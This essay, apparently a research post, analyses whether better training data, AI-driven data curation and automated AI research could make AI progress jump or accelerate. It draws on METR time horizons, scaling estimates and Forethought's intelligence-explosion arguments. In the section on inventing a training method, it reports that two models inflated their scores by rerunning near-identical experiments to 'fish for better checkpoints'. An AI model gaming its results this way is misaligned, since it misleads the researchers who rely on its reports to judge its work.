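If progress has depended on paying experts to cover one skill after another, it should continue skill by skill. Millidge roughly agrees, and thinks such work is unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence. The need for so much expert work also made Millidge expect human-level AI later, because it suggests that models lack some basic ability to learn. Millidge admits that the post offers little detailed evidence, but the experiment on Patel's website came out the way Millidge had bet it would.

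### Why loss is a poor measure of data

The experiment compared models by benchmark scores, whereas most scaling research uses loss. Loss works well for comparing two model designs trained on the same text, but it can be misleading when the models are trained on different text.

Suppose half of a training collection is cookie notices, on which a model's loss is 0.5, and half is articles, on which its loss is 3.0. The average loss is 1.75. A developer removes the notices and trains a new model, whose loss on articles is 2.8. Loss on the training collection has risen from 1.75 to 2.8, even though the new model predicts the articles better.

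Testing both models on the same text avoids this problem but favors the model whose training data is more like the test. A model trained on the Pile would probably do better on patents, and one trained on OpenWebText might do better on web pages, so neither result would show which collection is better in general.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give this as a reason for not testing data. They started from an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out where the gain came from.

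First they took individual improvements out of a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than 2x. All the improvements together, including the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the Transformer, cut it by 7.9x. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x, so improvements to model design overlap too.

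The rest of the explanation is scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, and by extrapolation it reaches 352x at the compute used for leading models in 2023. A better balance between model size and amount of text contributes another factor of 3.7, and all the other changes tested in the paper or taken from other studies contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

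Better data may account for some of that remainder. At the later experiment's rate of 1.51x a year, improvement from 2019 to 2023 would come to 5.2x, which fits. The agreement could easily be a coincidence, because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated over several orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope would change their total a lot. They also list better ways of dividing text into tokens and many minor innovations as possible explanations for the remainder.

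In one large comparison of data sets at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, well above the budgets on Patel's website, most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. DCLM-Baseline's creators reported a tenfold gain for their data set. If both figures are right, progress in public data was slow for years and then took one large step. A tenfold gain equals ten months of progress at 16x a year. But private developers already had their own filters, so none would have gained the full factor of ten by switching to DCLM-Baseline.

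### What scale-dependent methods imply about speed

When a method's advantage grows with compute, its gains arrive over years. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was about 77 times as compute-efficient as the LSTM at 2017 compute levels, and that this advantage grew to several hundred times as developers built larger models. Measured efficiency would therefore have kept rising even without further inventions.

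The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Mixtures of experts appear to become 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs as training runs grow, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at about 2x.

A new way of using data could cause a surprise if it helped little in small trials but a lot at the frontier, because developers might not discover its value until they used it in a full-sized run. Strict filtering seems to do the opposite, helping more in small trials than at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues mention a more favourable 2022 result by Sorscher and colleagues, in which loss fell exponentially with the amount of data, instead of as a power law, when the researchers had a good enough way of choosing examples.

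In an ordinary scaling law with β = 0.3, each halving of the avoidable loss from limited data takes about ten times as much data. With exponential improvement, each halving would take the same added amount of data. If 1 trillion well-chosen tokens halved the loss, another trillion would halve it again. The possibility of exponential improvement is probably the best theoretical reason to think a perfect filter could break the trend. Gundlach and colleagues note that in practice the difference between most data sets has been moderate.

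In the Epoch AI essay on software progress, Anson Ho weighs better data against scale-dependent methods. Ho estimates progress at 10x a year, which implies a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. The two models' designs differ too little to plausibly explain a gain that large, so something else must have contributed. Training on a stronger model's output can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of the model it imitated for about 3% of the training compute. As with rewriting, though, this helps whoever is in the lead less.

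Ho concludes that better data and methods that need scale both matter, but that neither explanation fully fits the evidence. Some studies tried to exclude models trained on other models' output and still found very fast progress. But capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than methods that need scale. Estimates of the rate of progress range from 1.1x to 300x a year, so they can't show whether any particular year contained a jump.

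### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for jumps across the history of technology in its *Discontinuous progress investigation*. For a measure such as the energy released by a kilogram of explosive, the researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years ahead of it a new invention was. They found ten events that were clearly more than a century ahead on at least one measure, including the first nuclear weapons. Because they searched for likely cases, the count doesn't show how common such jumps are.

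Because AI improves so fast, a jump of a given size equals fewer years of progress in AI than in a slower field. A hundredfold gain in efficiency is 100 years of progress in a field that improves by 4.7% a year, but 20 months in one that improves 16x a year.

In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt counts two massive breaks in AI. The first is the arrival of deep learning at substantial scale, starting with the image-recognition system AlexNet in 2012. The second, which he is less sure about, is the scaling up of generative pretraining, starting with GPT-1 in 2018.

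Two breaks in 20 years suggest one every ten years, though Greenblatt would also accept one every seven or one every 20. If breaks arrive at random, the chance of at least one within three years is

1 − e^(−3/T)

where T is the average number of years between them. That comes to 26% for T = 10, 35% for T = 7 and 14% for T = 20. These are chances of a massive break from any cause. A break caused by better use of poor data would have to be less likely.

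Data played a part in both of Greenblatt's cases. AlexNet depended on a large new supply of good data, more than a million photographs labelled by people. GPT-1 is a closer precedent for the kind of overhang described in the argument about self-sorting models. Before GPT-1, developers of language systems usually needed labelled examples of each task and could make only limited use of ordinary unlabelled text. Generative pretraining made that text the main source of a model's abilities.

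GPT-1 opened up a large unused resource, the world's text, but developers could draw on it only as fast as they could build larger models. GPT-3, the first model in the series that could do many tasks from a few examples in the prompt, came two years later and took far more compute.

### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

METR's time horizon is now the measure that people discuss most when they ask whether AI progress has sped up. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt software tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the probability of success:

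p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is how long the task takes a human, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the probability is one half. Models are usually several times faster than humans at tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

A model's time horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success but one hour at 80%.

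The trend has become steeper at least once. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the longer term, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, found 196.5 days over the whole period and 130.8 days for models released since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days.

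Progress was about 50% faster than its historical rate, but no model made a very large leap. Greenblatt had thought it possible that a rapid increase in RL would bring the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes.

### The pace since September 2025

After that disappointment, Greenblatt expected steady progress. In his September 2025 post, he wrote that if the existing trend continued, models would within three years complete half of all easily checked tasks that take a professional a month. If a month is 167 working hours, reaching that point from GPT-5's horizon requires the horizon to double every 5.8 months. The table compares this pace with what METR later measured.

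| When METR reported it | Model | Measured horizon | Horizon at Greenblatt's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 50 min | about 3 h 20 min |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | about 4 h |
| November 2026 | Best public models | up to 27 h | about 12 h |

The horizon for Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher. The horizon for Opus 4.6 comes from Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. By November 2026, the best public models were six to seven months ahead of Greenblatt's pace, or a little over one doubling.

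Other forecasters also underestimated progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published predictions for 2026 in mid-January. Within weeks, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software engineering predictions already looked much too conservative.

Each time horizon is a rough measurement, so the table is better evidence of a faster trend than of a jump between any two models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The November figure also comes from newer and harder tasks, because the old set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Doubling times are more dependable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-estimated how long humans take on the tasks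 and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, although considering failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The same proportional increase in horizon can represent different amounts of improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with little real improvement, whereas going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder. Some of the apparent jumps among earlier models may have come from crossing the 2-to-30-minute range. This doesn't affect the models in the table, whose horizons are all well above 30 minutes.

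The tasks are also neater than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted. So part of the faster trend may be specific to the kind of task that METR can grade.

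### How much better tasks contributed

The skills that have improved most are the ones that RL can train directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November tests also included work that requires judgment. Models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. If a general improvement in reasoning had driven the acceleration, these skills should have improved more.

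SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* gives a more direct reason to credit RL. It reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from later training. Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then faster progress fits this account.

RL needs practice tasks, so better use of data almost certainly contributed to the faster trend. But developers were also using much more compute for RL, and no public study has separated the effect of better tasks from that of more practice. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January update, links the faster trend to the growth of RL compute and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027.

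Suppose RL starts at 1% of a developer's training compute. Multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%, and multiplying it by ten again brings it to about half of the new total. After that, RL compute can't grow much faster than the whole budget, so a developer can go through this period of faster growth only once. The 3.6-month doubling time in November suggests that the slowdown had not begun by then, at least on tasks that a computer can check.

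### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-measured jump between models in 2026 was in a narrower skill, cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. On this index, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 model, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

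The jump was much less clear for finding flaws. In April, 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Anthropic had given selected organisations up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. In curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also described the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

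Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of Mythos Preview's lead came from better data. An earlier version, saved partway through development, was about as good as GPT-5.5 on these benchmarks, so much of the lead must have come from something Anthropic did between that version and the April one. Anthropic could have used better cybersecurity practice tasks, or it could have trained the model more on the same tasks.

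Size is another likely cause. Todd notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. Training such a model on the same amount of text takes five times the compute, equivalent to seven months of growth at 16x a year. Some of that increase in size would have happened anyway, and price is only a rough guide to size, but the larger size could account for a good part of the lead. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, concludes that the model was on trend for its size, and that the real change was developers' renewed ability to build larger models.

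Todd also considers other explanations for the jump, such as Anthropic catching up after falling behind on some benchmarks, or models learning general skills for long tasks. Todd thinks it unlikely that AI tools made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to cause the jump, and estimates that the tools were speeding up overall progress by a factor of about 1.2.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

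METR's later study of Anthropic found a larger speed-up than either Todd or Greenblatt had expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, and METR estimated about 2x. Over a year, Greenblatt's range would add two to four months of progress, while a doubled pace would add 12. If METR's estimate is right, the speed-up is a larger departure from the trend than the Mythos jump, although it built up over many models.

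METR thinks AI systems doing research and development caused most of the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes part of it to AI progress having become easier, and gives the gains from RL as an example. Better data could have contributed through either route. METR's researchers saw Anthropic's internal figures on pretraining and RL, but METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the acceleration came from better text or better practice tasks.

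## AI systems that improve their own training data

Sorting or rewriting a fixed collection of text produces gains that eventually run out. AI systems could avoid this limit by improving their training data in a loop. A model scores, rewrites or creates training material, a developer trains a better model on it, and the better model does the same work more skilfully, so each gain could be larger than the last.

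### When gains build on each other

Suppose the first round of AI-led data work yields a gain worth one month of ordinary progress. If effective compute normally grows 16x a year, that is a compute multiplier of 1.26x. The total gain then depends on the ratio of each round's gain to the previous round's gain.

| Round | Months gained, ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
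| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 1 | 7.6 |
| Total | 2.0 | 6 | 20.8 |

Suppose the first round of improved training data adds one month of progress, and each later round adds the previous round's gain multiplied by a fixed ratio. With a ratio of 0.5, improvements get harder to find faster than the models get better at finding them, and the total gain never exceeds two months. With a ratio of 1.5, the gains grow without limit but start slowly. If each round takes six months and ordinary progress continues alongside it, the first three releases bring 7, 7.5 and 8.3 months of progress instead of six, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The sixth release brings 13.6 months.

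A finite stock of data eventually ends the loop, whatever the ratio between successive gains. If better sorting of existing text can give at most a 16x gain, or 12 months of progress, the fast loop uses 8.1 of those months in its first four rounds. The fifth round would otherwise add 5.1 months, but only 3.9 remain. To keep improving after that, the models would have to create new data or find better ways to learn.

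Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that once AI automates AI research, the feedback from better AI to faster research could overcome diminishing returns. Their conclusion covers AI research in general, and the returns to work on training data could be lower.

### Agents that choose training data

Commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment with old and new web text, Ryan Greenblatt said that many past improvements in pretraining data look like ones automated researchers could find by trial and error, training small models on different selections of data and keeping whatever works best. If so, progress in data might speed up a lot once AI does the research.

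In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent wrote programs to select 2.6% of ClimbMix, a collection of 400 billion tokens of web text that Nvidia had already filtered. After each attempt, the researchers trained models with 125 million parameters on a sample of the selection and gave the agent the result. Each search ran for 200 attempts. The researchers then tested the two winning programs, one chosen for low loss and one for benchmark scores, on larger models.

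| Model size, parameters | Loss with random selection | Loss with the better winning program |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.9484 | 0.9475 |
| 286 million | 0.8477 | 0.8473 |
| 537 million | 0.7806 | 0.7791 |
| 897 million | 0.7346 | 0.7334 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.7055 | 0.7064 |

The gains from the agent's data selection were statistically significant up to 897 million parameters but disappeared at 1.3 billion. At 897 million, the selection lowered the loss only about 1/24 as much as enlarging the model to 1.3 billion did. If progress runs at 16x a year, that gain was worth a few days. The task was hard, though, because the text was already good. Two standard filters designed by people did clearly worse than random selection.

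One part of the study is closely related to the argument about a model that learns which text to trust. Meng and colleagues had another model count the false claims, reasoning steps and invalid reasoning steps in documents. An agent that used these counts reached a loss of 0.9502, compared with 0.9504 for an agent that used only document length and repetition, and 0.9518 for random selection. The difference between the two agents is well within the noise. For very small models, then, information about errors in documents was hardly more useful than information about their length and repetition. Larger models might benefit more.

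Agents made bigger gains in a study of a model that answers questions about images. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to choose 10,000 of 665,000 training examples. Each agent had ten attempts and saw the test scores after each one.

| Training examples | Average score on eight tests |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8 |
| 10,000 at random | 31.9 |
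| 10,000 chosen by the better of two published methods | 33.3 |
| 10,000 chosen by Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.7 |
| 50,000 at random | 33.4 |
| 100,000 at random | 33.7 |
| All 665,000 | 37.1 |

The examples the agent selected worked as well as ten times as many random examples. The published method's selection already matched nearly five times as many, so the agent improved on existing human work by a factor of about two.

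In most attempts, the agent only changed how many examples came from each source. Giving it a list of strategies or research papers did not raise its best score. When the researchers required it to adapt a published method in every attempt, it tried new ways of selecting data in 67% of attempts, up from 27%. Its best selection then scored 34.9. Average results kept improving up to 50 attempts. Agents can therefore use extra computing time to produce better data, but in this case people still had to tell them how to do research.

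Trial and error can also select data that fits the tests too closely. To guard against this, *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) keeps the final tests separate from those that guide the agent's search. Cost is also a problem at the frontier, because no developer can afford to train 200 full-sized models to compare 200 filters. *DataSense-Bench* (2026) comes closer to that situation by having agents predict which data will work best without training a model on any of it.

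### A test of inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study from Epoch AI, tested whether models can invent better ways to learn. It used self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. SDPO is a good test here because it helps a model learn more from practice attempts. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to find a new method that beat a strong baseline.

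Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, while Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's figure would be 35% without a correction for how much its method slowed training. Its gain seems to have come from copying older methods.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In a data loop, a model that behaved like this could pass useless changes on to its successor, and people would have to check every result.

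The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but neither matched its result. Astra did best, with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO. Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt to implement SDPO after several failed experiments. Implementing a known idea was evidently still difficult for these models.

The test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. But other evidence is consistent with its result. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents without internet access compete to speed up training. The agents made progress with techniques similar to published ones, and no run produced a fundamentally new method.

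### Helping before working alone

Greenblatt doubts that AI will suddenly become able to build its own good practice tasks (RL environments), because he expects it to help people build them long before it can do so alone. In the Redwood Research post, he guesses that engineers take a few days to design a good new class of RL environments. A model might therefore need a time horizon of at least 24 hours at 80% success, which he expected around September 2028.

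Models may reach a 24-hour time horizon at 80% success sooner. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 80% success was about a fourteenth of its horizon at 50%. If that proportion still holds, the best models have a horizon of about two hours at 80% success. If that horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 24 hours around the end of 2027. That date could easily be too early, because the tasks behind these figures are neater than the work of designing an environment.

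Models already do a good deal of the work of developing AI. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller OpenAI model after a fairly vague instruction, and Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle incremental work between major paradigm shifts.

Gradual automation can still end in a rapid speed-up, because most of the increase in output can come from automating the last few per cent of the work. If AI does its share instantly and people do the rest, automating half of the work doubles output, automating 90% raises it tenfold, and automating 99% raises it a hundredfold.

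Computing power limits this effect, because researchers also need it for experiments. Forethought roughly estimates that ten times as much research labour would make software progress about 3 times faster and AI progress as a whole about 2 times faster. The estimate assumes that the speed of software progress grows with the square root of labour, so 100 times as much labour would make software progress 10 times faster. That would be a clear break from the trend, but it would build up over the time it took to automate the last few per cent of the work.

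### The limit of human work

The same Forethought essay, from September 2026, examines whether a lack of data could prevent a software intelligence explosion. In this scenario, automated researchers improve AI so much that each advance speeds up the next, even though computing hardware stays roughly constant. The essay concludes that data problems would slow the process but not stop it from accelerating.

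Filtering removes text far below the standard of the best human work, rewriting adds text close to that standard, and paying experts for demonstrations brings the data closer still. But all of these methods rely on quality that already exists in people or in what they have made, which limits how good the data can become. To go beyond human work, AI systems would have to make better data themselves, for example by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and training a successor on the result.

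This limit applies more to individual documents than to what a model can learn by combining them. If 11 people each answer a question correctly 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority answer is right 92% of the time. A model that learned to combine their answers would be more accurate than any of them, without training on any superhuman text. Combining answers wouldn't help when everyone makes the same mistake, and filtering by a model is also weakest in those cases.

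Reinforcement learning can already produce superhuman training data. An expert can build a task that they can't solve but can check, and a model's successful attempts become the data. Forethought therefore expects data quality to keep rising past the human limit, but to take more resources to improve.

New techniques raise a different problem, which the essay calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models can work with the Transformer because their training data includes millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If an automated researcher invents a replacement, later models might have only a few papers to learn from, and could be worse at using it than today's models are at using the Transformer. In the experiments with mixed data, models learned almost nothing about subjects that came up too rarely, which supports this concern.

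A developer could have AI systems write thousands of varied examples that use a new technique. Today's researchers are spared this work because the internet already supplies their examples. The extra work might also lead developers to avoid promising techniques. Once models can learn new subjects from a few examples, most of this work is no longer needed.

### Slower progress can still accelerate

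Forethought argues that both problems make every stage harder by about the same amount. In its example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and then one month to reach superintelligence. If a shortage of data lengthens both steps by 50%, they take six months and one and a half months. Progress is slower, but the second step still takes a quarter as long as the first.

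The argument doesn't need the handicap to be exactly equal. Acceleration stops only if the handicap grows faster than the steps would otherwise shrink.

| Steps without a data shortage | Both take 1.5x as long | First takes 1.5x as long, second 2x |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months, then 1 | 6, then 1.5 | 6, then 2 |
| 4 months, then 3.5 | 6, then 5.3 | 6, then 7 |

If progress would otherwise accelerate as fast as in Forethought's example, the handicap would have to more than quadruple between the steps to prevent the acceleration. If each step would otherwise be only slightly shorter than the last, a 15% increase is enough. People who already expect a very fast explosion therefore have the most reason to accept the claim.

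There are reasons to expect the handicap to grow. The first new techniques will probably be variations on the Transformer, so human writing will still help models understand them. Later ones may have little in common with anything people have written about. Checking results could also get harder as the work goes beyond what human experts can judge.

The paradigm tax could also shrink, because each generation may learn better from few examples. Forethought also considers that data quality may have been getting harder to improve for years as it approaches the human limit. The existing trend would then already include that slowdown, and progress could be faster than expected once AI was past the limit. Forethought leans towards a single slowdown at the limit itself, but notes that data in many areas is already close to the limit. If software progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect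 is probably small. The author would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

Crossing the limit could temporarily interrupt the acceleration. Suppose one step takes two months and the next, the first after the limit, would have taken one and a half. If crossing the limit makes that second step 50% longer, it takes two and a quarter months, so progress briefly slows.

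Forethought treats limited computing power as a more serious obstacle, because some methods work well only in large training runs. Its *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses estimates from Gundlach and colleagues to show the size of this effect. Between 2017 and 2025, training became about 21,400x more efficient as developers scaled up (doubling every 7 months), but only about 155x more efficient at a fixed 10^18 FLOP (doubling every 13 months). If the future resembles the past, an explosion without more hardware would have to rely on the slower rate.

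### Learning from far fewer examples

A method that learned from a few messy examples, as people do, would have a much larger effect than a better filter. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that developers have made little clear progress towards such a method, and that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. A person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, which is between 50,000 and a million or more times as many.

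The comparison is rough, because models also learn far more facts than any person. But the gap remains for single skills. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and an educated adult doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn a new programming language. Some people reply that evolution did most of the training in advance. Patel answers that the human genome is only about 3 gigabytes, too small to hold the terabytes of parameters in a leading model. But the genome could hold a very good learning method, which AI researchers would need to find.

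Larger models can't close the gap under the usual scaling law. An infinitely large model removes the size term, A/N^α, so the data term, B/D^β, can grow by the same amount without raising the loss. With the constants from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the size term is 0.82 times the data term when a developer balances model size and data optimally. The data term can therefore grow by a factor of 1.82, so the model needs 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten.

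Ensembles have done a little better. The Slowrun contest reached a data multiplier of 12.9x on 100 million tokens, which is about half of what a person hears and reads by adulthood. Even if that gain held at the frontier, it would only reduce a gap of 100,000x to almost 8,000x. Models also show little sign of having become better at learning during use. Epoch AI had models play the game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and found that newer models started with higher scores but didn't learn any faster.

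A single discovery could change this quickly. If one method made every token as useful as 1,000 and needed no extra computation per token, its compute multiplier would also be 1,000x, equal to about 30 months of progress at 16x a year. Forethought expects such a method to generalize far beyond the tasks on which researchers developed it. The learning method behind AlphaZero produced networks that mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Similarly, people can learn string theory even though their brains evolved for hunting.

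Discovering the method late could make the jump larger. According to Forethought's notes on scale, a method that gives a 3x gain today might give a 100x gain when developers have much more computing power. But this growth also makes a long delay less likely, because even a poor version of such a method would stand out in large experiments.

The discovery might also come as several smaller ones. Forethought lists four possible routes: better training algorithms, better learning during use, synthetic data and entirely new approaches. If all of them contribute, developers will adopt the gains one at a time. A new method could also need far more computation per token, as ensembles do, which would make its compute multiplier much smaller than its data multiplier.

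It is also unclear whether AI systems could make the discovery themselves. A commenter on the Forethought essay suggests that good research judgement in a fast-moving field depends on learning from few examples. If so, automated researchers might need the ability they are trying to invent. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* says that AI will probably need new paradigms to learn efficiently, though it reports that optimists such as Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expect them to arrive quickly. In the current tests, agents mostly recombined known methods, which favours the more cautious view.

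Developers with such a method would need far less text of every kind, so they might leave most of the rejected web pages unused. Messy data would matter most for skills that no good collection covers, such as those used every day in a particular job. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would produce about 300 years of experience. It guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, if companies agreed to share their records.
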